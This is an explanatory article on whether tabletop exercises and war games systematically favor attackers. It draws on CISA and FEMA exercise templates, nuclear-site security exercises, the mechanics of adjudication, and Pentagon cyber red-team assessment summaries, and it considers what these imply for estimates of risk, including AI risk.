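# Do tabletop exercises systematically favor attackers, and what does that mean for AI risk estimates?

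## What is a tabletop exercise, and what would it mean for one to favor the attacker?

In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles discuss how they would respond to a hypothetical crisis, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic, without using real forces or systems. Governments, armies and companies use these exercises, and related but more competitive war games, to prepare for events that are too rare or too dangerous to practice on. Many of these exercises and games end with the attacker ahead. Officials and researchers use the results to help judge how serious threats are, now including threats from artificial intelligence. Such a result may be evidence about the threat, or it may only reflect how the organizers designed the exercise, and telling which requires some knowledge of how the exercise was run.

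### A typical exercise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes tabletop exercises that any organization can download and run. CISA's (2024) exercise for companies that supply the Defense Department takes three hours. It opens with twenty minutes of threat briefing and opening remarks, continues with two one-hour modules separated by a break, and ends with a twenty-minute discussion called a hotwash. The players are the technical staff, lawyers and personnel managers who would handle a real incident. A facilitator presents the situation and asks questions, and note-takers write down the answers.

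On Day 1 of the scenario, government agencies warn that state-backed hackers are sending deceptive emails to small defense suppliers. The players discuss what they would do with the warning. On Day 11 an employee with elevated access clicks a link in one of those emails and enters a password. The players describe their staff training and how they keep software up to date. By Day 24 the network is slow and an unusual amount of data is leaving it. On Day 30 files vanish, the computers lock and business stops. Customers call about their stolen data on Day 33, and on Day 50 investigators confirm that the intruders used stolen credentials.

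Nothing the players say changes these events. If they say on Day 1 that they would immediately tighten every login, roughly as the fictional warning urges, the employee still gives away the password on Day 11 and the files still vanish on Day 30. Nobody in the room plays the attacker, who exists only as text in a manual. CISA's *CTEP Exercise Brief Slide Deck Template* (2020) states that "events occur as they are presented." The breach is a scripted success, meaning that the exercise assumes the attack works rather than testing whether it would.

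In its handbook for planners, CISA (2021) defines a tabletop exercise as "a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario" and tells planners to start at least three months ahead. During the exercise, organizers give players new information in pieces called injects. For larger exercises, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has planners write a timeline of injects and the actions they expect from players. If the players miss an important expected action, the organizers can send a "contingency inject" to give them another chance to take it. According to FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the timeline "ensures necessary events happen so that all objectives are met."

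A debriefing, or hotwash, follows play. The hotwash questions in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) cover whether the exercise met its objectives, what went well, which gaps appeared and the next steps for closing them, but not who won. The facilitators and evaluators then meet on their own, each naming three strengths and three weaknesses, and write a report with deadlines for improvements.

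### War games and live exercises

A war game can have a winner because opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for simulating battles. A red team plays the attackers, a blue team plays the defenders, and a control team runs the game. (British doctrine calls the opposing players a red "cell" and keeps "red team" for people who challenge a plan's assumptions.) Play often goes in turns. Each side chooses its moves, then the control team decides what they achieve and describes the new situation.

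Adjudication means deciding what a move achieves. The UK Ministry of Defence lists four ways to do it. Umpires can use their professional judgment, apply fixed rules and data, often with dice to supply chance, or start from the fixed rules and overrule them where the outcome looks wrong. Alternatively, everyone in the room can agree on a likely result.

The two sides do not always have equal freedom. According to *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional military games fail, the friendly side (blue) always consists of players, but the control team may run the opposing side (red) itself. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* allows organizers to constrain red so that the game meets its objectives. It also allows them to constrain blue and leave red free when the sponsor wants to learn about the adversary.

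A live exercise involves real people, equipment or networks. For example, a red team might attack a working network with the owner's permission. Much of the outcome doesn't need a judge's ruling, because the team can try a stolen password and see whether it opens the system. The organizers still choose where the attackers start and what they may attack.

The labels "tabletop exercise" and "game" are unreliable. The Pentagon typically uses "tabletop exercise" to mean a structured war game in which military staff work through scenarios to find gaps in their capabilities, according to *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. FEMA, meanwhile, counts some events as games even when the organizers have decided the consequences of the players' actions in advance. It is more useful to check whether any decision by the players could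 have made the attack fail than to rely on the name.

### What exercises are for

Organizers run exercises to train people, find weaknesses, compare plans, and sometimes estimate how likely an event is. Only the last use requires the exercise win rate, the share of runs that the attacker wins, to be realistic.

Training often works best when the attack succeeds every time. A fire drill would waste time if it began by calculating whether the building would catch fire. Similarly, if a company stops a simulated intruder on Day 11 of an exercise, it doesn't get to practice what it would do if the intruder were still there on Day 30.

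A single run of an exercise can reveal a weakness. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day of the game, and the crossing took 34 days. Germany won before the British could help. The shortage of ships was a real weakness in British shipping, regardless of how likely the war was or which side would have won it.

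A game used to compare plans only has to rank them correctly, so an error that affects every plan equally does no harm. The arms maker FMC once used a game to examine a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different partner would be better, and they didn't need to know the probability that either merger would succeed. The head of the company disliked the answer and had them replay the game several times with different assumptions, but the conclusion didn't change.

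The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a war game can show that something is plausible, but not that it is probable. NATO Allied Command Transformation likewise advises against using games alone to predict likely outcomes. Weuve and colleagues call a game "healthy" if it meets its objectives. By that definition, a training game that the attacker always wins can be healthy and still be useless as a forecast.

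People use games as forecasts anyway, and the forecasts are sometimes right. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the designer of a commercial board game adapted it for the US Joint Staff. In later runs the war ended in two turns with almost no American losses, which was closer to the actual outcome than many people's expectations. One accurate result is little evidence of how often such games are right. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) includes a rule never to claim that a single war game has validated anything.

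### Three meanings of "favors the attacker"

People who say that exercises favor the attacker may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

People who say an exercise favors the attacker may mean that the attacker's success is scripted, as in the CISA exercise. The attacker then always succeeds, so the result is not evidence of how hard the attack is.

Saying that an exercise favors the attacker may mean that its rules give the attacker more advantages than the same situation would in reality. The umpires might assume, for instance, that malicious software always works or that defenders take a week to notice it. Some organizers lean this way on purpose. Lt. Gen. Hinote of the US Air Force told The Washington Times (2021) that its games are probably harder on the friendly side than a real conflict would be: "You lean toward 'worst case'." This is sensible for finding weaknesses,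 but it also means that the friendly side should lose a larger share of those games than it would of such wars.

Or they may mean that the organizers chose a rare situation and played it fairly. For example, a game could be set on a holiday weekend while the head of security is on a plane. Its result may be correct for such weekends, but a reader would be wrong to assume it also holds for an ordinary workday.

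One formula covers all three:

real success rate = sum over conditions of P(success given condition) × P(condition)

The attacker's overall chance of success in real attempts is the average of its chances under each condition, weighted by the share of those attempts made under that condition.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 80% of the time against an unwarned defender and 10% of the time against a warned one, and that the defender is unwarned in 20% of real attempts. The real success rate is then 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24, or 24%. An exercise that assumes no warning would produce a rate of 80%, more than three times as high, even if every ruling in it is accurate.

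Scripting replaces the 80% with 100%, so the result teaches nothing. Generous rules inflate the success rate within a condition, and the effect on the total depends on how common that condition is. If umpires wrongly allow a 90% success rate against unwarned defenders, the total rises only from 24% to 26%. If they wrongly allow 30% against warned defenders, it rises to 40%, because four-fifths of attempts meet a warned defender. An exercise in which defenders are never warned cannot reveal the second error.

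An exercise that lets the red team strike by surprise may be realistic, because real attackers also choose their moment. The formula can account for this if the weights count attempts rather than days, since a defender might be off guard on one day in fifty and still face most attacks on those days. If 90% of real attempts found the defender unwarned, the real rate would be 73%, close to the exercise's 80%. Whether letting the red team choose the moment favors the attacker therefore depends on how often real attackers achieve surprise.

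With the same numbers, an exercise that favors the attacker can even rank two plans in the wrong order. Suppose plan A hardens the network, so that attacks on an unwarned defender succeed 40% of the time instead of 80%, and plan B buys better intelligence, so that only 5% of attempts come without warning. Plan B is better, because it lowers the real success rate to 13.5%, while plan A lowers it to 16%. But in an exercise where the defender never gets a warning, plan A halves the attacker's wins and plan B appears to do nothing.

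### What would show a systematic tilt

A high win rate for red teams is weak evidence that exercises favor the attacker. Jeff Pollard, a Forrester analyst, told TechTarget that the red team wins more often than not in cyber exercises, and that this doesn't mean the blue team failed. Red teams could win more often because the rules favor them, because attacking is easier in reality, or because sponsors mostly pay for exercises about the scenarios they fear. To show that exercises systematically favor attackers, researchers would need to find that red teams win more often than comparable real attacks succeed, and that this holds across many exercises.

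Scripting is the easiest part to check because the documents show it. Someone could count how many exercises in a large collection gave the defenders no decision that could have stopped the attack. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, have suggested a similar review of the Pentagon's games, including how many have no adjudication and only ask participants for a plan against a fixed scenario. Such a count would take a lot of work, and GAO found that even people inside the Defense Department face barriers to obtaining data on past games.

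Testing the rules takes repeated play. Organizers can run one scenario many times and change a single rule, which shows how much that rule affects the win rate but not which version is realistic. To check realism, they can replay a past attack whose outcome is known. Curry, in *Playing the Future*, describes repeated war games of past cyber operations, which analysts use because cyber conflict lacks the long record of campaigns that conventional war has. If red teams won such replays clearly more often than the original attackers did, that would suggest that the rules favor the attacker or that the players benefited from hindsight. A handful of runs would not be enough to show such a difference, because eight red wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

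Judging whether the chosen situations are rare requires knowing how often attacks of a given kind succeed in the historical record (the base rate) and under what conditions attackers made their attempts. The record also overstates attackers' success, because failed attacks go unrecorded far more often than successful ones. An employee who deletes a deceptive email, for example, usually reports nothing. An exercise that inflates attackers' success could therefore look accurate when compared with the record.

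The search also has to include exercises that disadvantage the attacker. Hinote spoke of the temptation to structure a game so that one's own side wins. In Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in 2002, the red team sank the blue fleet. Anderson and Dilegge recount that the organizers restored the fleet several times and took capabilities away from red until blue could hold its own. If such biases were as common and as large as those that help attackers, exercise results would still be unreliable, but they would not systematically favor the attacker.

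## Which rules of an exercise decide who wins?

Most exercises have some rules that help the attacker and others that help the defender. Both kinds appear in *TTX as a Tool for Scenario Development* (2025), a US National Nuclear Security Administration training module for people who protect research reactors from sabotage. The exercise is a war game, although it is called a tabletop exercise (TTX). One player commands the guards and another the attackers. They take turns moving pieces on a map of the site, each turn normally covers 15 seconds, and a facilitator decides the outcome of gunfights.

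The attackers' capabilities have to match the site's design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that the site must be able to defeat. Within that limit, eight rules affect who wins.

| Rule | Side it helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers choose the target, route, time and conditions | Attacker | Attackers who know too little to choose well |
| The guards do not know the target or the route | Attacker | Leaks and informants |
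| Nothing gives the attack away beforehand | Attacker | Suspicious purchases, or strangers watching the site |
| The attackers are well trained and assault effectively | Attacker | Mistakes, quarrels and faulty equipment |
| The facilitator may give the attackers an advantage, to probe the defense more deeply | Attacker | Even-handed rulings |
| The guards detect the attackers at a set point | Defender | Sensors that miss, and alarms that guards ignore |
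| Equipment works unless the attackers damage it | Defender | Broken cameras and dead batteries |
| The guards follow their training and their plan | Defender | Tired, absent or confused guards |

Five of the eight rules help the attacker, but the count means little, because one rule can outweigh all the others. The agency also tells players that the exercise is meant to explore how well the guards' plan works and is not a win-lose game.

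*Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Evans, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with similar rules and reports its outcome. Specialists from two US government laboratories, Sandia and Idaho, attacked and defended an imaginary site with three small reactors. The red, blue and control teams each had one cybersecurity expert and one physical protection expert, and people alternated between attacking and defending.

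Before each scenario, red and blue planned for about an hour in separate rooms. Red moved first, opening with a cyberattack on the site's security system and then advancing on the ground until the guards or sensors detected it. Blue could respond only after that. The team that wasn't moving stayed out of the room, so neither side saw the other's moves. Play ended when red carried out its sabotage, when blue had stopped every attacker, or when red had too few people left to succeed.

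The defenders won all three scenarios that stayed within the assumed threat. In the first, the attackers conceded after losing three people. In the third, the defenders lost one guard and one guard tower. In a fourth scenario, the attackers had capabilities beyond the assumed threat. The defenders still won, but they lost six guards and two towers. At the end, one attacker and one guard entered the reactor building at the same moment, and the guard won. If the guard had lost, the attackers might have won the scenario.

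Surprise, secrecy and the first move were therefore not enough to put the attackers ahead. How much each rule matters depends on the numbers assigned to it.

### The choice of target and moment

Suppose a site has ten routes to its reactor, and each one independently has a 10% chance of being weak. An attacker who picks a route at random finds a weak one 10% of the time. An attacker who knows which routes are weak finds one whenever at least one exists, which happens 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). An attacker who has time to check only three routes finds a weak one 27% of the time. The site is equally well defended in all three cases.

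The informed attacker's advantage over the random one requires the weaknesses to be independent. If all ten routes depend on a single fault, such as a stolen password, both attackers succeed 10% of the time.

Real attackers scout a target when it stays in one place, can be observed without much risk, and is valuable enough to justify the wait. A nuclear site meets the first condition and probably the third. A criminal who sends the same deceptive email to thousands of companies doesn't scout any of them, so each company faces something closer to the 10% figure. The criminal still finds the weakest companies, because those are where somebody answers. An exercise that gives the attacker perfect knowledge of one company would overstate that company's risk, though it might describe the risk to the industry as a whole quite well.

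Scouting can also alert the defenders. If each inspection of a route carries a 5% chance of doing so, an attacker who inspects all ten routes alerts them 40% of the time. This lowers the chance of finding an opening without alerting them from 65% to 39%, or to 52% if the attacker stops at the first weak route. Under the National Nuclear Security Administration's rules, attackers can plan around the site's weaknesses, and their preparations never alert anyone. Each assumption may be reasonable separately, but together they give attackers the benefits of scouting without the risk of detection.

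The same arithmetic applies to the choice of night, with ten nights in place of ten routes. The module lets the attackers pick the night, but its rules also have the guards follow their plan every night, so the attackers can never choose one when half the guards are ill or asleep. This restriction could matter a great deal, because Evans and colleagues concluded that the attackers would have succeeded in some of their scenarios against a tired, understaffed or disorganized guard force.

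### Hidden plans and advance warning

Organizers hide the attackers' plan because a guard commander who knew the target could post everyone beside it, and the exercise would favor the defender. The National Nuclear Security Administration also restricts information throughout play. Players may act only on "earned" information, meaning what their people could see, hear, sense or learn from someone else, and they must not explain the reasons for their moves.

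In the reactor exercise, the attackers also weren't told the guards' planned response, so they couldn't design their assault around it. Such a rule helps the defender wherever real attackers could learn the response by watching drills or bribing an employee.

Hiding information from players is hard because the rules can reveal it. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer game that normally ran in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on the way. The officer kept the ship's radars off until the shorter turns gave a warning that no real captain would get, then switched them on and fired at the incoming missiles.

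Evans and colleagues tested the value of early warning directly in the reactor exercise. They replayed their third scenario after adding a center that monitored the site's networks for intruders. Its analysts noticed the cyberattack and alerted the guards, who stopped the attackers just after they breached the outer fence. Blue won both versions, but only in the one with monitoring did it lose nobody. The comparison slightly overstates the value of warning alone, because the monitoring also prevented the attackers from disabling the sensors. Evans and colleagues say that few plants, if any, monitor these networks in this way, so an exercise without early warning may be fairly realistic for cyberattacks on nuclear security systems.

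The training module gives the guards no early warning, which helps the attackers, but it also helps the guards by having them always detect the attackers at a set point. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025), a companion module, calculates a site's effectiveness by multiplying the chance of interrupting the attackers by the chance of then defeating them. If guards win 90% of the fights they reach in time, and the exercise assumes they always arrive in time, the site appears 90% effective. If in reality the sensors miss the attackers or the guards arrive late in one attack out of five, the site's effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

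The two assumptions can nearly cancel out. Suppose the police break up half of all plots before anyone reaches the fence. The attackers succeed in 28% of the attacks that take place, so they succeed in 14% of all plots, which is close to the exercise's estimate of 10%. Correcting only one of these two large errors would make the estimate less accurate.

### Assumed competence

Organizers often assume that both sides perform well, which gives more help to the side whose plan has more steps that could go wrong. If an attack takes six steps and a real team would get each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan works 53% of the time, even when nobody resists. If the defenders need only three steps, also at 90% each, their plan works 73% of the time. An exercise that assumes every step succeeds raises both figures to 100%, which nearly doubles the attackers' success rate and increases the defenders'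 by a little over a third.

Organizers can have a good reason for assuming a capable attacker. In a talk titled *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2011), a professor at the US Naval War College, distinguished two purposes an exercise can have. If organizers want to know how blue copes with what red is capable of, red should be the most dangerous opponent its capabilities permit. Finding out what red would actually do is much harder, because the players have to think like the real adversary. Most security exercises have the first purpose. Their results describe what happens when a capable attacker turns up, so to work out a real success rate, one must also estimate how many attackers are that capable.

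Organizers also limit what attackers can do. In slides on exercise design for the World Institute for Nuclear Security, Hungate (2026) asks people who play attackers not to behave like supervillains. In the reactor exercise, the red team could not use previously undiscovered software flaws, and its cyberattacks could use only abilities that real attackers had already demonstrated.

Assuming that the attackers are skilled doesn't make the players good at planning attacks. The imaginary attackers had military training, but two specialists wrote their plan in about an hour. Evans and colleagues attribute part of red's defeat in the second scenario to a decision not to send its whole force inside the fence, and they list other choices that might have served red better in the third. A real team with months to prepare might have caught such mistakes. The attackers in the exercise therefore had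 better execution than many real groups could manage, but probably worse planning than the most dangerous ones.

### Where play starts

Every exercise begins partway through an attack, with the attackers' earlier steps scripted to succeed. In the reactor module, the attackers have already found recruits, obtained weapons and reached the site without interference. The group in the 2025 exercise also began with a cyberattack, which worked in all four original scenarios. The control team had to decide whether the cyberattack was within the group's abilities, which is easier than deciding how often it would work.

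The starting conditions can greatly affect how often each side wins. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Cyber Physical Attack* (2026), computer simulations of a sabotage attack on an imaginary small reactor begin from 16 conditions, which differ in which security systems the attackers have already disabled. The defenders won between 96.5% and 99.8% of the runs in 12 of the conditions, about 65% in two, and only 16% or 17% in the last two.

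Attackers would therefore win more than 80% of the time in an exercise that always opened in one of the two worst conditions for defenders. Averaged over all 16 conditions, they win 16% of the time. Neither figure is the real success rate, because real attackers wouldn't reach each condition equally often. If they reached one of the worst conditions in one attempt out of ten and lost 98% of their other attempts, they would succeed about 10% of the time overall.

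Some games about AI start later still. A late start shows only how likely the attacker is to win from that point, so a risk estimate has to multiply that figure by the chance that an attacker gets that far. Starting late can also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because a game that opened with the alarm already ringing would leave out every attack that never set it off.

### How long play lasts

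The number of turns affects who wins, because each turn gives the defenders another chance to detect the intruder. If they have a 10% chance per turn, they catch 27% of intruders within three turns (1 − 0.9^3) and 88% within twenty. If the organizers stop after three turns and count an undetected intruder as a win for red, red wins 73% of the time. But if a real intruder would need twenty turns to do any damage, the correct win rate for red is 12%.

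Ending the game early can also make it impossible for red to win. An intruder who needs five turns would complete the attack 59% of the time if given them, but never in a three-turn game. If the organizers count unfinished attacks as defeats, red's win rate is zero. Whether an early finish overstates or understates red's chances therefore depends on how the organizers score an attack still under way when time runs out.

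A short exercise also puts the attacker at a disadvantage if the defenders would tire in a longer one. Suppose the defenders' chance of detecting an intruder is 10% per turn for the first five turns, then falls to 2% because the analysts are exhausted or have stopped taking alarms seriously. Over twenty turns, they catch 56% of intruders. Someone who saw only the first three turns and assumed the rate would hold would predict 88%. Patient attackers can exploit this by waiting, or by setting off false alarms until the defenders ignore them.

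Whether exhaustion can develop during an exercise depends on the length of a turn. Twenty turns of 15 seconds last five minutes, which is too short for guards to tire much. In an exercise like the reactor module, guards would have to start out tired, but the assumption that they perform as trained rules that out.

Attackers are also at a disadvantage when organizers cut the time to prepare. After the third scenario, Evans and colleagues wrote that a red team with more time for surveillance might have broken into the reactor building and perhaps caused a release of radiation. The one-hour limit on planning may therefore have decided the result. Other games allow far more time. In US Navy Warfare Development Command games, each side has two weeks to prepare a move, according to *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the proceedings of a Naval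 War College meeting. Extra time helps defenders too, but an attacker who can study a fixed target probably gains more from it than a defender who doesn't know what to prepare for.

Practical limits often decide when a game stops. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College writes that a military game, unlike a chess game, can't continue until someone wins. It has to end on schedule because the players' time is expensive. When play runs late, the director usually skips ahead to the phase that interests the sponsor. Someone then has to assume what both sides did in the missing days, so the umpires end up inventing part of the story. A defender who would have found the intruder on one of those days loses that chance unless the umpires think to include it.

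Other exercises stop when the organizers are satisfied. Under an older guide, Sandia National Laboratories' *Tabletop Exercise* (2010), play continues until the referees feel the objective has been achieved. Another procedure practically guarantees that the defender finishes ahead. In Sandia's *PPS Analysis of Floating Nuclear Plants* (2026) ("PPS" means physical protection system), a red team attacks a ship that carries a reactor. The organizers look for weaknesses, improve the defenses and run the attack again, stopping once they have dealt with all two or three scenarios. This is a good way to design a ship, but the final score shows only that the defenses can handle the attacks used to improve them.

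### Turning chances into results

Umpires who estimate every probability correctly can still distort the result when they turn those probabilities into events. In the reactor exercise, a computer simulated each gunfight 100 times. The teams treated a fighter who fell in at least 60% of the simulations as out of action for the rest of the scenario, so a 60% chance of falling counted as a certainty.

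One such ruling does little harm, but the errors compound over a series of rulings. If a defense must win three independent gunfights in a row, with a 60% chance in each, its chance of winning all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, but under the 60% rule it always wins.

The rule can favor the attackers just as much. If the guards have a 59% chance of stopping each of three attackers, the rule means they never stop any of them. In reality, they would stop at least one 93% of the time. A difference of one percentage point in each fight can therefore reverse the result of the scenario.

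Rounding of this kind also hides how secure a victory was. A blue team with a 95% chance of winning each fight would win four in a row 81% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would do so 13% of the time, but the two winning streaks look identical on the map. Repeating the same moves would produce the same result, so the four victories in the reactor exercise don't establish a 100% win rate for the defenders. Even four wins in four independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 40%.

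Rolling dice avoids the problem with rounding, because an event with a 60% chance then fails 40% of the time. In Sandia National Laboratories' 2010 guide, referees check whether a shot is possible and then roll for the result. But one lucky roll may decide a single run, so organizers need many runs to learn anything about the win rate. Rounding suits a group that has one afternoon and wants to follow a typical course of events. A group that wants a probability would do better to simulate the entire attack many times and round only at the end.

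Some umpires also depart from their best estimate on purpose. The National Nuclear Security Administration says that rulings should be fair but allows an occasional advantage for the attackers. If the guards' plan would stop the attackers at the fence, letting them through shows whether the next layer of defense works. Any success the attackers have after that depends partly on the umpire's help.

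### Umpires as players

Umpires need some knowledge of how the world works to calculate the chances of an outcome. Downes-Martin argues that they have it for small battles but lack it for many of the problems that people most want to game. They can use physics and a long record of small-unit combat to judge what can happen when two patrols meet, but they have no such record for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. In a game about such a war, the umpires decide what is possible, then which possibility occurs, and then how much each team learns about it, though they know little more about the subject than the players do. In effect they invent the rules during play, which makes them the most powerful players in the game. In the published version of the argument, Downes-Martin (2013) calls it a mistake to regard them as impartial controllers.

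By this standard, the reactor exercise's treatment of gunfights is fairly well supported, apart from the rounding, while its rulings on the cyberattack depend more on judgment.

Burns and colleagues record a Cold War game in which one ruling may have decided whether a nuclear attack took place. The team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency plan, and the control team carried it out without giving the players the chance to order it. One participant in the 2022 meeting said the control team should have asked first, because a contingency order is much easier to write than to give. The players said that with more time for discussion they might not have used nuclear weapons. The attack was therefore partly the control team's decision, which limits what the game shows about how readily leaders use nuclear weapons.

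Umpires also have little time to make rulings. Burns and colleagues report that in a typical five-day game at the Naval War College, with two moves a day, umpires have about two hours to rule on each move. In one large game, they received an average of 683 orders per move. Sorting the orders can take up to a third of the available time.

Jeremy Sepinsky, a game designer at the research organization CNA, is less pessimistic than Downes-Martin about expert judgment. He told the 2022 meeting that experts who debate an outcome and compromise can produce an account accurate enough for most uses of a game, and that confidence should grow with the number of experts and their knowledge of the subject. Downes-Martin would reply that nobody is an expert on a war that has never happened, and that experienced people tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. At the same meeting, Pete Pellegrino,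 who leads adjudication at the college, similarly doubted that anyone could really explain how to repel 20 bombers from the sea.

Downes-Martin's evidence comes mostly from general psychology, such as experiments in which the least competent people greatly overrated themselves. It doesn't compare umpires' rulings with what happened in real conflicts. It gives good reason to distrust the rulings, but it doesn't show which side they favor.

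The purpose of the game is a better clue to which side it favors. Downes-Martin notes that in many games the umpires choose outcomes that force players to face the problems the sponsor cares about. For example, an attack has to succeed if the sponsor wants to practice recovering from it, and a new defensive system has to work if the sponsor wants to demonstrate it. Downes-Martin (2014) also notes, in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, that sponsors and other senior people often try to influence the design even during play. Weuve and colleagues describe the extreme case, a game built around a predetermined outcome, which breaks if a player seriously tries to win.

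These writers propose remedies that rely on record-keeping. Rubel wants umpires to write down every major assumption behind a ruling, so that analysts can later discard conclusions that depend on a doubtful one. He is especially concerned about "hand waves", in which umpires let a force do something that nobody has shown to be possible. Downes-Martin would go further and study the umpires in the same way as the players, recording what they believed and what they meant to convey. A nuclear game in 2009 collected this kind of data from its players, but not from its umpires. He would also give less weight to the players' decisions, since people are poor at predicting what they would do in a different situation, and more to the beliefs behind them, which he hypothesizes will carry over into real crises.

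A written record would also help with rules that no umpire in the room chose. Rubel recalls that a computer model used to judge moves in a large student game gave friendly aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Programmers had apparently entered the figure before pilots had night-vision goggles and infrared imaging, and it stayed for years while others updated the rest of the model. The staff found it only because the players commanding the friendly aircraft kept complaining about their results. An error that made those aircraft too effective would probably have drawn fewer complaints. If players mostly challenge rulings that hurt them, and most players are on the defending side, the remaining errors will tend to help the defender.

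## Do attackers win cyber exercises because of the rules or because attack is easier?

In a scripted tabletop exercise about a cyberattack, the rules alone explain why the attacker succeeds. In a live exercise, the red team has to break into a working network and may fail, so the result is some evidence of how hard the attack is. According to summaries of such tests that the Pentagon has published for many years, its red teams have had growing trouble getting into military networks but usually succeed once inside. Many of the rules they work under help the defender, so the rules don't explain those successes well.

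### Scripted and live exercises

In 2024 CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. For four hours, more than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia worked through how their organizations would share information and coordinate a response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system.

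CISA's page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists goals that include finding opportunities to share information, examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, and finding gaps in response plans. A second exercise tested a draft handbook for handling such incidents. All of these goals require an incident to respond to, so the attacker's success was written into the scenario.

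In CISA's announcement of the first exercise, Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence said that attackers have an advantage because people are discovering weaknesses in AI applications so quickly. He may be right, but the exercise couldn't test his claim because participants spent its four hours practicing the response to a breach.

The Pentagon's live tests are the job of the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Congress told the office to assess cyber defenses during major exercises, and the program began in fiscal 2003. DOT&E pays for military red teams to imitate foreign hackers on the networks that headquarters and units actually use.

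DOT&E puts its detailed results in classified reports. Its public summaries describe trends in words, without an exercise win rate. Readers can't work one out from the number of events, because the total for fiscal 2025, at least 70, included tabletop exercises and cooperative sessions in which attackers and defenders shared what they found.

### Getting into the network

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, its review of fiscal 2018, covers more than 50 assessments of military commands and services. In a growing number of cases, red teams had more difficulty getting through network defenses or keeping their access. An analysis of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 also found that defenders were getting better at detecting red teams. One Army red team took part in more than 200 events in fiscal 2018 and met its objectives in most of them, but it needed extra time more often than before.

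In its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* review for fiscal 2023, DOT&E judged that the outer defenses were effective at most of the commands and services it had assessed. Defenders at several commands stopped the red team before it reached its objectives more often than in earlier years. DOT&E reported in its *2024 Annual Report* that access to many networks was harder to gain and keep than in previous years, and it repeated the finding for fiscal 2025.

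Better defenses are only part of the explanation. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E also blamed a lack of time to prepare realistic attacks. By fiscal 2023, it said, the red teams had lost many of their experienced members over several years. That loss would make networks harder for them to enter even if the defenses hadn't changed.

The fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that red teams at two or more commands made no progress that year even after the organizers gave them access to the network. This result is harder to explain by a lack of time because those teams didn't need to spend time breaking in, although better hackers might still have done more with the access.

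The networks that DOT&E tests may also be better defended than the rest. DOT&E reported that each assessment ends with advice on fixing the problems it found, and that commands almost always do better the next time. A year later, DOT&E added that many areas still had few sensors to detect intruders, including some networks tied to critical infrastructure and weapons. A trend among commands that red teams test repeatedly may therefore not hold for the whole military.

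Real attackers may also have improved faster than defenders. DOT&E estimated in fiscal 2018 that defenses weren't improving fast enough to outpace foreign hackers, and wrote in fiscal 2022 that defenses were falling behind. If so, attacking could be getting harder for a military red team while getting easier for a foreign intelligence service.

Attackers can also get in through buildings or by radio. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E sponsored nine tests of physical security, and the teams found weaknesses at several sites that would let an intruder who got inside a building reach the networks. A Pentagon spokesman told DefenseScoop that radio attacks become more attractive as ground networks improve, although they are harder to carry out. DOT&E reported that fairly simple radio attacks disrupted critical missions in fiscal 2023. The missions have therefore become safer by less than the growing difficulty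 of breaking in over the network suggests.

### Starting inside

DOT&E reported in fiscal 2023 that red teams generally succeeded once they got past the outer defenses. It repeated this in fiscal 2024 and added that its red teams could get into critical networks with enough time and resources.

DOT&E therefore advised the Pentagon to routinely give red teams immediate access instead of making them spend limited time breaking in. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what an intruder could do, but it means the break-in succeeds by design.

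Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red team gets into a network 60% of the time and reaches its goal 80% of the time once inside. Its overall success rate is 48%. If better outer defenses halve its chance of getting in, the overall rate falls to 24%. A test that begins inside the network would give 80% both before and after the change, so it would overstate the attackers' chances and wouldn't show the improvement.

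An attacker's chance of success after entry also varies. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* review for fiscal 2021 reported that red teams had difficulty disrupting critical missions where well-trained people actively defended a network built on "Zero Trust" ideas. These networks are designed on the assumption that an intruder is already inside, so users have to prove they are entitled to each piece of data.

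Few networks had reached that standard. By fiscal 2024, DOT&E had not yet seen a complete Zero Trust system. In one test, the protections failed because the network was poorly maintained. In another, the software meant to protect the data wasn't working.

### Rules that help the defender

The clearest bias in the Pentagon's exercises favors the defender. Every exercise that DOT&E took part in during fiscal 2021 included a red team, but the people in charge seldom let it cause the disruption that a real enemy would, because they worried that it would spoil the rest of the training. According to DOT&E, this gave troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence," and they never learned to recognize a cyberattack quickly or respond to it.

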